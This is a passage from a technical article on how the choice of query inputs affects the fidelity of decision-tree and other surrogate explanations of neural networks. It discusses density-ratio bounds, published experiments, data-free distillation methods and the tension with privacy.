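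In the example, the ratio is $0.95/0.1 = 9.5$ for inputs below 0.1 and $0.05/0.9 \approx 0.056$ for inputs above it. The bound for the first surrogate is $9.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475$, which equals its error on real inputs because all its errors lie where the ratio is largest. Improving on the bound therefore requires some knowledge of where the errors are. For the second surrogate, whose errors all lie where the ratio is smallest, the bound is $9.5 \times 0.4 = 3.8$, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

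By the same bound, guaranteeing 95% fidelity on real inputs requires an error of at most $0.05/9.5$ on the queries, or about 99.5% fidelity. That is hard to reach with a tree that asks one question, and the ratio can be much larger than 9.5. If there are 23 features and real inputs are spread evenly and independently over half of each feature's range, the ratio is $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million. Only about one uniform query in 8.4 million then falls in the region where real inputs occur.

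Where $Q$ has no mass, the ratio is infinite and the bound permits any error. Suppose the explainer in the example had queried only between 0.1 and 1. The surrogate "1 above 0.6" would match the network on every query but have a fidelity of 52.5% on real inputs. Because 95% of real inputs lie outside the queried range, the query results would be consistent with any fidelity from 5% to 100%.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* describes unbounded ratios as "quite common", and two bell curves are enough to produce one. If real values follow a bell curve twice as wide as the one the queries come from, the ratio is about 200 at four query standard deviations from the centre and grows without limit farther out. If the queries have the wider curve, the ratio stays bounded. Spreading queries too widely is therefore safer than spreading them too narrowly, although with many features a wide spread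 leaves very few queries near any real input.

Pagnoni and colleagues also give a bound on $\text{error}_P(g)$ that stays finite, $\text{error}_Q(g) + 2d$, where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of inputs. When error is the share of disagreements, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the inputs on which $g$ and $f$ disagree are one such set. In the example with uniform queries, $d$ is 0.85, and the bound without the factor of 2 is 0.90, much weaker than 0.475. With queries only above 0.1, $d$ is 0.95, and the same bound gives the 5% floor on fidelity found above.

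The main result of Pagnoni and colleagues is more hopeful. If a learner can efficiently learn a class of functions from the right distribution, it can also learn the class from the wrong one, given more data and a bounded ratio. It does this by reducing its error on the inputs it sees until the error is small even when multiplied by the bound. But this requires the class to contain the true function, which here is the network, and readable classes rarely do. The error on the queries therefore has a minimum, which is 5% in the example. A million more uniform queries would locate the threshold at 0.6 more precisely but would not reduce that error.

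### Surrogates that can copy the network

With a second split, the tree can test whether $x$ is above 0.6 and, if not, whether $x$ is below 0.05. This tree reproduces $f$ exactly, so its error is zero under every distribution and the factor of 9.5 has no effect. Ordinary greedy fitting finds both thresholds, given enough uniform queries. The explainer had to choose between two opposite accounts only because a tree with one split could represent just half of the network's behaviour.

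Statisticians know the same effect from regression. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and the model is a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly over $[0, 1]$, the best line has a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly over $[0, 0.1]$, the best slope is 0.1. Someone who reads the slope as "the effect of $x$" gets two answers that differ by a factor of ten, although each is correct for its own inputs. A model with a squared term recovers $x^2$ in both cases.

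Most of the earlier results suggesting that a sufficiently flexible method avoids this problem assumed that the model class contains the true function. Gogolashvili and colleagues drop this assumption for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that runs from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the data grow, the fit converges to the function in the class that is closest to the truth, with closeness measured over the distribution of the fitting inputs. If the class contains the truth, the fit converges to the truth whatever that distribution is. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) adds that the effect of the mismatch fades gradually as capacity grows, because the best fits under the fitting and real distributions both approach the true function, and so approach each other.

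This is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because people keep a surrogate's capacity low so that they can read it.

Extra capacity also requires enough queries to make use of it. With ten uniform queries, there is a 60% chance that none falls below 0.05, in which case nothing in the data would lead a tree with two questions to put a threshold there. With a hundred queries the chance is 0.6%, so the problem soon disappears in one dimension, but it may not with 23 features. No amount of capacity helps in regions where $Q$ never produces queries.

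The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each input by $p(x)/q(x)$ so that, on average, the weighted loss over the queries equals the loss over real inputs. In the example the weights are 9.5 and 0.056, and fitting with them gives the right surrogate, "1 below 0.05", from the same uniform queries. The unequal weights make the fit less precise. By the usual formula, 10,000 weighted queries give about the same precision as 1,100 unweighted ones from $P$. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that capping very large weights can make the fit converge faster.

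Importance weighting requires queries everywhere that real inputs occur. It also requires the ratio of the real input density to the sampling density, so it cannot help someone who has no idea what the real inputs look like. It is valuable in ordinary learning because labels for the right inputs may be unavailable, but someone fitting a surrogate can label any input by running the network on it. If they know the real distribution $P$ well enough to calculate the weights, they can usually draw inputs from $P$ and query those. Weighting is probably most useful when someone has already made the queries and cannot repeat them.

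### Eight networks without their training data

In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to such an explainer. They used it as a comparison for a method that produces the surrogate from the network's weights. They trained one small network on each of eight sets of tabular data, mostly medical and financial. They then set the data aside, drew 10,000 artificial inputs, ran the network on them and fitted an ordinary decision tree of depth at most three. They measured fidelity on real test cases.

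The inputs were drawn in three ways. One scheme used a uniform distribution for every feature, and another used a bell curve. The third, a mixed scheme, picked one of five common types of distribution at random for each feature, with random settings. The percentages below are averages over ten trials.

| Data set (number of features) | Mixed | Uniform | Bell curve | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
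| Titanic survival (9) | 71.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 | – |
| Medical insurance (9) | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | – |
| Breast cancer, original (9) | 83.6 | 39.4 | 31.9 | 68.1 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic (10) | 56.4 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 71.4 |
| Heart disease (13) | 74.7 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 60.0 |
| Cervical cancer (15) | 65.4 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 84.7 |
| House loans (16) | 77.1 | 96.9 | 59.8 | 86.9 |
| Credit card default (23) | 69.2 | 74.8 | 34.3 | 74.7 |
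| Mean of all eight | 73.2 | 72.8 | 59.7 | – |

The last column, inferred from Marton and colleagues' results, shows the fidelity of a surrogate that ignores its input and always gives the network's more common answer. For six of the data sets, at least one type of surrogate they fitted had exactly the same fidelity in all ten trials, although each trial used fresh queries. That surrogate almost certainly gave every test case the same answer, so its fidelity is the share of test cases for which the network gave that answer, and the remainder is the share of the other answer.

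On those six data sets, always giving the network's usual answer would match the network 74.3% of the time on average. The sampled trees averaged 71.1%, 67.7% and 50.1% under the three sampling schemes, so they were less faithful on average than a constant guess made without any queries. Results varied a lot between data sets, however. Sampling worked well for heart disease under all three schemes, and uniform queries gave 96.9% for house loans. The test sets are also small, with only about 30 cases for heart disease, so one patient moves that score by more than three points.

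Both the choice of inputs and the limit of three questions per path could lower a sampled tree's fidelity. Fitting a tree of the same depth to the network's outputs on the training data would help separate the two, but Marton and colleagues do not report such a tree for any of the eight data sets. Comparing the sampled trees with a constant answer partly fills this gap. A tree of depth three can represent a constant, so wherever a sampled tree has lower fidelity than the constant, a better tree was available within the limit. For the first breast cancer network, the trees fitted to bell-curve queries scored 31.9%, while the constant scored 68.1%. The depth limit cannot explain that difference, and 10,000 queries are plenty for fitting so small a tree, so the cause was the choice of inputs.

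Marton and colleagues do include a tree fitted to the training data in some artificial tests with two features, where they can draw the results as maps. In one, most of the data sat in a small area at the bottom left, and the network's boundary ran through it. The tree fitted to the training data followed the boundary closely there. As in the worked example, the trees fitted to sampled inputs described a large area with few or no data, here at the top of the map. The best of them reached a fidelity of 36.2%.

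In *Explaining Neural Networks without Access to Training Data*, the preprint of the same study, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2022) plot average fidelity against the number of queries and find no considerable gain above 10,000. This fits the convergence theorem of Bastani and colleagues, since the tree converges to a limit that depends on $Q$ and can be a poor tree for $P$.

The results for more complex surrogates are mixed. Soft decision trees averaged 76.1%, 82.8% and 51.3% under the three schemes. Marton and colleagues attribute the trees' generally higher fidelity to their complexity, since a more complex surrogate is less likely to neglect an important region. That agrees with the theory, but it does not explain why the average for bell-curve queries fell by more than eight points, or why the figure for uniform queries on credit card default fell from 74.8% to 38.8%. A surrogate with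 more capacity can also fit the network's behaviour on irrelevant inputs more closely.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) compares artificial inputs with real ones for local surrogates. Burger trained a random forest on six features from census records and fitted linear surrogates around 250 individual people. Surrogates fitted to inputs resampled from similar real records had a mean squared difference from the forest of 0.0064 on nearby real people. For surrogates fitted to LIME's default inputs, the difference was 0.0172, nearly three times as large. Shuffling each feature separately among the resampled records raised the error only to 0.0066. This shuffling breaks the links between features but keeps each feature in a realistic local range, so the result suggests that broken links explain only a minor part of LIME's larger error. LIME's generator differs from the resampling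 in several ways at once, and Burger does not attribute the larger error to any one of them.

### The credit card tree

Marton and colleagues examine one misleading tree in detail. It comes from the mixed scheme and explains a network that predicts whether a credit card client will miss the next payment. The data cover 30,000 clients in Taiwan, with 23 features such as age, credit limit, and the bills, payments and delays of the past six months.

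The tree first splits on whether the client paid more than 373,000 New Taiwan dollars six months ago. (The paper's introduction describes this as last month's payment.) If so, the tree predicts "no default" regardless of its later splits. It does not take earlier missed payments into account. A reader would conclude that one large payment settles the matter for this network.

Six of the 30,000 clients fall in that branch. All six end up in the same leaf, so the remaining questions on that side don't separate any clients. On the other side, 29,928 clients land in a single leaf with the prediction "default". The tree predicts "no default" for only seven clients, while the network predicts it for roughly three quarters of them. The tree's fidelity is 25.3% on real data, compared with 82.7% on the artificial queries.

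The scaling of the features probably explains much of this. Marton and colleagues rescaled each feature so that the smallest value in the data became 0 and the largest became 1. A few payments are huge, so almost every real client ends up near 0. The generated inputs cover much more of the scale, so many of them represent clients with enormous payments. The network's treatment of such clients was therefore a large part of the behaviour the program was fitting, and the tree's first question was about them.

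The density-ratio bound gives a rough idea of the mismatch. The error was 17.3% on the queries and 74.7% on real clients, so the maximum ratio must be at least $74.7/17.3$, or about 4.3. It is surely far higher.

This tree was an unlucky result, since the mixed scheme averaged 69.2% over ten trials on the same data, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. But that average is still below the 74.7% that a constant answer would score, and an explainer without real data cannot tell an unlucky tree from a good one. More flexible surrogates had the same problem. In the preprint's appendix, a soft tree fitted to the same network matched it on 90% of the queries but only 25% of the real data.

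Some generated inputs describe things that cannot exist. Another of Burger's tests added random bell-curve noise to five numerical features of real census records. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss. Most people have neither, so adding noise to the two zeros makes each one negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Burger points out that impossible inputs do not by themselves prove a surrogate wrong. But the surrogate uses part of its small capacity to describe how the network treats people who could not exist, and nothing in training required the network to treat them sensibly.

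### Which inputs should count?

The discussion so far has treated real inputs as the standard and faulted sampled inputs for differing from them. Marton and colleagues defend this standard. They argue that a good explanation should match the network where many data points lie, and that matching it in sparse regions matters less, since people care little about how a model treats inputs "that do not occur in reality".

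This premise is hard to dispute for inputs that never occur, but it also applies to inputs that are merely uncommon, since both have low density. In the worked example, the surrogate with 97.8% fidelity is wrong about every input above 0.6, which is 2.2% of real inputs. If each input is a patient, a hospital with 100,000 patients has about 2,200 for whom the explanation is false, and an auditor may have been hired to look at exactly those patients.

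We can put this concern into the formula. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of misdescribing the network at $x$. The expected cost of a surrogate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[c(x)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x)\neq f(x)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[c(x)]\cdot \text{error}_{P_c}(g),$$

where $P_c$ is the distribution whose density is proportional to $p(x)\,c(x)$. To care more about some inputs is therefore the same as choosing another reference distribution. In the example, suppose that a mistake above 0.6 costs $c$ times as much as a mistake elsewhere. The surrogate "1 below 0.05" then costs $0.022c$ and "1 above 0.6" costs 0.475, so the better choice changes once $c$ exceeds about 21. A factor of 21 is not extreme if the common error is an unnecessary blood test and the rare one is a missed cancer.

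The population can also change. Pagnoni and colleagues describe a health model built on data from people affiliated with universities, who are younger than average and have better care, and then applied to everyone. A surrogate fitted to the original data would be faithful to the model for those people but might not be for the wider population. In the worked example, if the share of inputs below 0.1 falls from 95% to less than 47%, "1 above 0.6" becomes the better surrogate.

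Sometimes the purpose of a surrogate is to show how the network handles rare inputs. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the cart controller was useful because it revealed odd behaviour in situations that the training had hardly covered. A surrogate fitted only to densely covered situations would probably have missed this behaviour. People who test a network for robustness likewise want to know how it handles unusual inputs before it encounters them in use. Burger argues that no single region suits every purpose for local surrogates, and that strange inputs are legitimate if the explainer says the explanation is about them.

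A surrogate's average error over a neighbourhood can hide a larger error near the point being explained. Burger's first experiment used a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points, with local surrogates for 50 points near the network's boundary. The mean squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a point, but 0.109 close to the point itself. The overall error is an average of the errors in each region, weighted by how many test inputs fall there. Only 4.3% fell in the innermost region, so the larger error there had little effect on the average. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is more relevant to someone asking about that particular point.

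A network has no single global explanation at a given capacity, unless that capacity is enough to copy the network. There is one best surrogate for the bank's current clients, another for next year's, and another for the rare cases that worry a regulator. This gives some reason to doubt that training data are always the right standard, though they are a good one for explaining how the network treats people like those it learned from.

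An explainer who has to serve several of these purposes at once can draw queries from an equal mixture of $k$ reference distributions. Each distribution has a density at most $k$ times that of the mixture, so by the bound, the error on each is at most $k$ times the error on the queries. With two distributions the worst factor is 2, which is much better than 9.5 or 8.4 million. But this helps only if the error on the mixture is small. In the worked example, no tree with one question does well on both uniform and real inputs. The best one for an equal mixture of the two is again "1 below 0.05", which has an error of 21% on the mixture, 2% on the real inputs and 40% on the uniform ones.

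## Where can the inputs come from, with and without the training data?

Someone explaining a network can draw queries from a reference distribution only if they have examples from it or a way to generate them. The network's developer is in the best position to do this, because the training data supply examples and can be used to generate more.

### Reusing the training inputs

The simplest approach is to query the network on its training inputs, as Tan and colleagues and Frosst and Hinton do. This assumes that the network behaves the same way on those inputs as on new ones, which isn't true of an overfitted network. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, distilled image classifiers that correctly labeled every training image but only 78% to 96% of test images.

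If a network has a perfect training score, its final labels on the training inputs are the correct answers. A tree fitted to those labels is the same tree the fitting program would build from the data alone, or from any other network with a perfect training score. The tree may still have high fidelity, since the network is mostly right, but it contains nothing specific to this network. Output probabilities carry more information than labels, although an overfitted network tends to be too confident on its training inputs.

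Using inputs the network was not trained on avoids the problem. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for extracting rules, trains each network on 70% of the data and fits the surrogates to the network's outputs on test data. This leaves fewer examples for training the network, and measuring the surrogates' fidelity still requires other cases. With a few hundred patients, there may not be enough data for all three purposes.

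### Independent features and impossible inputs

Someone explaining a network can generate more inputs when the training data contain too few. The crudest method that uses the data draws each feature separately from its observed values, which is roughly what TREPAN does within tree nodes. Each value is then realistic by itself, but the combination of values may not be.

Suppose two yes/no features are always equal in reality, and each is true half the time. Sampling the features independently produces all four combinations equally often, so half of the sampled inputs are impossible. With three such features, 75% are impossible, and with ten, 99.8% are.

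A small surrogate may mostly describe those inputs. Suppose a hospital stores each patient's diabetes status in several fields that always agree. Half of the patients have diabetes and half have a fever, independently, and the network flags exactly the patients with a fever. No training record had diabetes fields that disagreed, so the network's output on such a record is arbitrary. It might flag the record if the first diabetes field is "yes".

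The surrogate is limited to one question. With two diabetes fields, a question about fever and a question about the first diabetes field each match the network on 75% of the independent queries, so the program's choice between them comes down to chance. With three, the diabetes question matches on 87.5% of the queries and the fever question on 62.5%, so the program picks the diabetes question. On real patients, however, the diabetes question matches the network only half the time, while the fever question always matches.

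A model extrapolates when it gives outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied how extrapolation distorts a common way of ranking features by importance. (A later version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.) The method shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling makes the feature independent of the others, so a model that uses both sex and pregnancy is queried about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women.

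Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula, a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 examples, and repeated this 50 times. When all the features were independent, the importance rankings agreed with the weights. When the first two were strongly correlated, the rankings for both kinds of model placed them above the other three features with weight 1, and often above the feature with weight 1.2. The ranking from linear regression stayed correct, because a linear model extrapolates well when the true relationship is linear.

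In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. Away from the data, the forest's predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature, and neural networks trained on such data differed from one another much more than they did near the data. Networks that behave alike on real inputs can therefore behave differently on impossible ones. A surrogate fitted to independent draws partly describes those differences, which no user will encounter.

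Kodavanti and colleagues saw a similar result when they evolved rule sets on random points from the input space. These rule sets were competent, but less accurate on the original data than rule sets evolved on that data. They suggest that the network has poor decision boundaries where training data were sparse, and that the new rules copied those boundaries. They also suspect that short rule sets are especially sensitive to such noise.

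The usual remedy is to draw a feature's value from those that are plausible given the other features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose importance measures that do this and report that these measures reduce or eliminate extrapolation. But drawing values this way requires some model of how the features vary together.

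### Densities and nearest neighbours

One such model is a fitted density, like the mixture of bell curves that Bastani and colleagues use. Features are independent within each cluster, so the mixture can only approximate dependence between them. Suppose two features are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are drawn independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.41. With $K$ equal clusters along the diagonal, this falls to about $0.41/K$, or 0.04 for ten clusters.

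This works well because the real inputs lie along a line. If they varied in five independent directions, the same precision would require about $10^5$ clusters, and most tables have fewer rows than that. Hooker and Mentch also doubt that density estimates are accurate in many dimensions.

Bucila and colleagues avoided density estimation altogether. Their method, MUNGE, changes each example using its nearest neighbour, as the tutorial *Model Compression and MUNGE* explains. Let $e$ be an example and $e'$ its nearest neighbour in the data. For each numerical feature $a$, with probability $p$, the program replaces both values with random draws:

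$$e_a \leftarrow \mathcal{N}\!\left(e'_a,\ \tfrac{|e_a-e'_a|}{s}\right), \qquad e'_a \leftarrow \mathcal{N}\!\left(e_a,\ \tfrac{|e_a-e'_a|}{s}\right).$$

The values on the right are the old ones, and the second argument is the standard deviation. If the two patients are 40 and 44 years old and $s=2$, the first patient's new age comes from a bell curve around 44 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second patient's comes from one around 40. For categorical features, the two patients swap values. Each pass through the data produces another artificial data set of the same size.

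MUNGE assumes that a mixture of two similar examples is also a plausible example. In the diabetes case, a patient's nearest neighbour will usually have the same diabetes status, so the fields still agree after a swap. If the neighbour's status differs, impossible records can appear because each field swaps separately. This happens more often when data are sparse and the nearest neighbour is far away. The tutorial also warns that the results are very sensitive to $p$ and $s$.

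### Generative models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce artificial inputs by training two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into inputs, and a discriminator classifies inputs as real or generated. Training improves both until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues compared GAN inputs with other query sets. In one experiment, they distilled a forest of 500 trees into a single tree, using nine artificial inputs for every real one. One task was to predict whether a web page would be of lasting interest, and another was to recognise events that involve a Higgs boson. For the web pages, they report AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

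| What the single tree learned from | Web pages (AUC) | Higgs, 100,000 examples (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the training data | 0.731 | 62.1% |
| Forest's outputs on the training data | 0.856 | 62.7% |
| Forest's outputs with MUNGE inputs | 0.879 | 69.5% |
| Forest's outputs with GAN inputs | 0.882 | 69.6% |

The forest itself scored 0.889 on the web pages. Artificial inputs clearly helped the tree, but whether they came from MUNGE or a GAN made little difference. Liu and colleagues tuned MUNGE's settings on the test set, which inflates its scores somewhat. With only 1,000 Higgs examples, MUNGE did slightly better than the GAN (60.3% against 59.0%).

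A GAN also has to learn from the training data, and it can fail when there is too little of it. On a photograph dataset with 100 training images in each of 256 categories, the GAN's images were almost useless for training a student, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the most common category and real training images score about 1.

For small images in ten categories, distilling on a mixture of real and GAN images worked best. A small network reached 66.2% accuracy without distillation, 71.5% when distilled on the training images and 76.7% when distilled on the mixture, compared with 78.1% for the large network. The real images were more useful for about the first ten passes, after which the small network began to overfit them. The same mixtures reduced accuracy when the small network learned from ordinary labels instead of the large network's outputs. A GAN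 may produce a picture that doesn't match its intended label, but the large network's output on that picture is by definition the right target for distillation.

Someone fitting a readable surrogate can probably expect smaller gains than these. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity, and they grew their trees with default settings, which don't limit depth. Such a tree can memorise its training set, so it gains a lot from new inputs. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves and can hardly overfit 100,000 examples. This agrees with the results of Bastani and colleagues, who found mostly small improvements over trees fitted to the training inputs.

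### Stored summaries

Someone without the training data may still have statistics computed from them. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Lopes, Fenu and Starner, 2017) describes a method in which the developer records how the network's units respond to the training data, such as their average outputs and how those outputs vary together. Someone else can then use these statistics to sample a target pattern of responses. They start with random noise as the input and adjust it, using the network's weights, until the network's responses are close to the target.

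Many different inputs can produce the same responses in the final layer, so the quality of the result depends on how much the developer recorded. On handwritten digits, a student network reached 68.8% accuracy with statistics from the final layer, 76.4% with statistics from all layers, and 91.2% with a compressed copy of the responses. Ordinary distillation on the real images reached 95.7%.

A developer who publishes a network for tabular data often publishes summary statistics without intending to, because many networks expect rescaled inputs and users need the scaling constants. If the constants are means and standard deviations, they give the explainer the typical range of every feature. The minimum and maximum, which Marton and colleagues used for the credit card data, are less helpful because they do not show how rare the huge payments are.

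A data holder could also provide a program that generates inputs. In *Synthesis Without Training* (2026), ordinary code computes a statistical profile of a private table, and a language model writes a sampling program from that profile. People can read and edit the program's rules, such as one that forbids a refund on an unpaid order, so an explainer could rule out some impossible queries. The method is meant for sharing data and testing software, and its developers claim no advantage when the data's value lies in joint patterns too complicated for a profile to summarise.

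### Inputs made from the weights

Many image classifiers already contain such statistics because they use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and keeps a running mean and variance of them during training. The published model includes these numbers. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) starts from random noise and adjusts it until the network assigns the chosen label and the signals inside the network have about the stored means and variances.

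Yin and colleagues tested the parts of this method on small images in ten categories, with a network that had 95.4% accuracy. When the images were generated only to make the network assign a chosen label, a student trained on them reached 13.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Adding a preference for smooth images raised that to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%. Also favouring images on which the student's and the network's outputs differed raised it to 93.3%. The first result suggests that searching for confident outputs can be a poor way to generate queries, since a network can assign labels with high confidence to inputs that look nothing like real ones.

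In 2019, Yoo, Kim and colleagues, in *Knowledge Extraction with No Observable Data*, trained a generator, KegNet, that needs the network's weights but no stored statistics. The generator receives a requested label $y$ and a list of random numbers $z$, and produces an input $x$. A separate network, the decoder, tries to recover $z$ from $x$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{(y,z)} \Big[ -\sum_i y_i \log f_i(x) \;+\; \alpha \lVert z - \text{dec}(x) \rVert^2 \Big] \;+\; \beta \exp\Big(\!-\sum_{j,k} \lVert z_j - z_k \rVert^2 \, \lVert x_j - x_k \rVert_1 \Big),$$

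where $f_i(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $i$, $j$ and $k$ run over the inputs in a batch, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights.

- The logarithm is small when the network assigns the requested label to $x$. With this term alone, the generator could produce a single input per label and ignore $z$.
- The decoder term, weighted by $\alpha$, is small when $x$ contains enough information to recover $z$. Different random numbers must therefore lead to different inputs, though the differences could be tiny.
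- The exponential, weighted by $\beta$, shrinks as the inputs in a batch move apart. Pairs with very different random numbers count more.

This loss has no term that favors realistic inputs. Yoo and colleagues derive it from a formula that includes the density of real inputs, but they drop that density because they cannot estimate it without data. The generator learns to make varied inputs that the network assigns to the requested classes, but these inputs may not resemble the training data.

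Yoo and colleagues tested KegNet on three tables of numerical features. They compressed each network, then trained the compressed copy on artificial inputs. The figures below are accuracies in percent.

| Data set (number of features) | Original network | Uniform inputs | Bell-curve inputs | KegNet inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle (8) | 99.8 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Pen-written digits (16) | 96.6 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
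| Letters (16) | 95.6 | 62.5 | 76.8 | 77.7 |

KegNet's advantage over the better of the two simple distributions was between 0.2 and 2.4 points. On photographs of house numbers, its largest advantage was nearly 40 points (63.4% against 23.8%). Random noise almost never looks like a photograph, but random values for eight or sixteen standardised features may be reasonably close to real ones.

### Inputs made from queries alone

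Most research on distillation without data, including recent work, measures the accuracy on images of students that are neural networks. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) generates images without access to the network's weights. It changes an image slightly in eight random directions, measures how the network's output changes, and moves the image in the direction that raises the probability of a chosen label. It repeats this up to 2,000 times per image.

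For one pair of networks, the student reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the original. Generating 40,000 images for it took 36 million queries, and the highest count among the four experiments was 755 million. That is far more than a customer of a paid interface could afford. By comparison, Marton and colleagues fitted their trees to 10,000 queries. The method also starts from smooth images and changes them smoothly. This suits pictures, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but the columns of a table have no such order.

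In *TabKD*, Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) designed a method for tabular data and measured the student's fidelity on real test cases. The method divides each feature into eight bins, with boundaries where the model's output changes. A generator then learns to spread its queries evenly over every combination of two bins from different features, and to look for inputs on which the student is wrong. The idea comes from software testing, where most faults depend on only a few settings at once. With 23 features, there are 253 pairs of features and 16,192 combinations of bins to cover.

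When the original model was a neural network, the student agreed with it on 91.0% of cases for census income, 95.6% for breast cancer, 96.5% for mushrooms and 97.0% for credit card default. The credit card figure is not directly comparable with the 74.8% that Marton and colleagues' trees achieved with uniform queries on the same data, because the two studies trained different networks. About 22% of these clients defaulted, so always predicting "no default" would be about 78% accurate. Three of the rival methods in Pereira and colleagues' comparison produced students with about that accuracy and about 90% agreement with the network, so those students probably predicted "no default" for almost everyone. If so, always predicting "no default" would match this network on about 90% of clients, and the 97.0% student improves on that by about seven points.

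Pereira and colleagues' student is a neural network with 32 hidden units, so it is not a readable explanation. A small tree might not do as well with the same queries. If two yes/no features are always equal, covering their combinations evenly puts half of the queries on impossible inputs, as independent sampling does. A student with enough capacity can learn the network's behaviour on both halves, but a tree with only a few questions has to trade accuracy on one half against accuracy on the other.

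### Real data from elsewhere

An explainer may also have real inputs that the network never saw, and using them requires only query access to the network. Yin and colleagues compared such inputs with synthetic ones by taking a large image classifier with 77.3% accuracy and retraining it from scratch on its own outputs.

The copy reached 76.1% with 215,000 of the network's training images and 72.3% with 127,000 photographs from an unrelated public collection. It reached 68.0% with 140,000 images synthesised from the network on the same training schedule, and 73.8% on a longer one. Ordinary photographs were nearly as good as the training data and did not have to be synthesised. Synthesising 215,000 training-sized images with the original version of the method would have taken about 2,800 hours on a graphics processor.

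Photographs are easy to substitute because an image classifier accepts any photograph. Tables are harder because they must contain the columns the model expects. A public health survey, for example, will not include the laboratory readings that a hospital's model uses, and filling them in again requires knowing how features vary together. A second hospital that buys the model has suitable records of its own. Its patients may differ from those in the training data, but their records are the right inputs for studying how the model treats them.

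### The conflict with privacy

People often withhold training data to protect those it describes, but a surrogate is more reliable when its queries resemble that data. Lopes and colleagues give biometric data as an example of data too sensitive to release. They then test their method on a network trained on celebrity faces, using records that can partly reconstruct the training set. Yin and colleagues point out that security researchers had already used a technique called model inversion to recover recognisable images of a class from a network.

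If the data holder wants to keep the distribution itself secret, such as the make-up of a bank's clientele, any generator good enough to reproduce it also reveals it. If only the individual records are secret, a generator can in principle reproduce the distribution without revealing any of them, but in practice it may copy some. MUNGE, for example, leaves each feature unchanged with probability $1-p$, so with nine features and $p=0.2$, up to $0.8^9$, or 13%, of its artificial records can be exact copies of real ones.

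*EdgeAI* (2019) describes a method that groups images into clusters and stores the network's average response for each cluster, along with the principal components, the main directions in which the responses vary. It asserts that these records contain no identifying information about the real images. That is plausible for large clusters, but if a cluster contains only one image, the stored average is the network's response to that image. The results of Lopes and colleagues also show that more detailed records give better queries, which is a reason to store more.

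Differential privacy formally guarantees a limit on how much any one person's record can change the generator, usually by adding noise during training. The noise distorts rare combinations of features most, because few records contain them. An auditor studying how a network treats unusual patients would therefore lose the inputs they need most.

The explainer can also work without seeing the inputs, by sending the fitting program to the data holder, who runs it on the real data and returns the tree and its fidelity. A tree of depth three contains at most seven questions, so it reveals little about any individual unless very few people reach one of its leaves. But the explainer has to trust the data holder to choose the inputs fairly, and an auditor investigating that organisation may be unwilling to do so.

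## Would a second sample give the same explanation?

Even with the right query distribution, an explainer fits the surrogate to a finite sample, and another sample may give a different surrogate. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, trained a random forest to tell malignant breast masses from benign ones. They then extracted a tree of depth three from the same forest 100 times, each time using a new sample of 1,000 queries. The most common tree appeared 44 times. At least 64 of the trees split first on whether the mass has an irregular shape, and at least 27 on whether it has a sharply defined margin. A doctor would conclude that the forest relies mainly on shape or mainly on the margin, depending on the sample.

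This happens because tree learners are greedy, choosing the question with the largest estimated gain at each node. If two questions have nearly the same true gain, chance determines which one the learner chooses. That choice determines which inputs go down each branch, so the learner chooses every later question for different groups of inputs. One swap near the top can therefore change the whole tree below it. Even when the learner chooses the same feature, a slightly different threshold changes which inputs reach the next node. Lu and Lee (2025) point out in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* that such variation grows with depth.

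Near ties are common when features contain similar information. A second data set used by Zhou, Xu and Hooker describes cell nuclei by their radius, perimeter and area, among other things. For a roundish nucleus, any one of these nearly determines the other two. On this data set, the most common tree appeared only 11 times in 100.

### Testing each question

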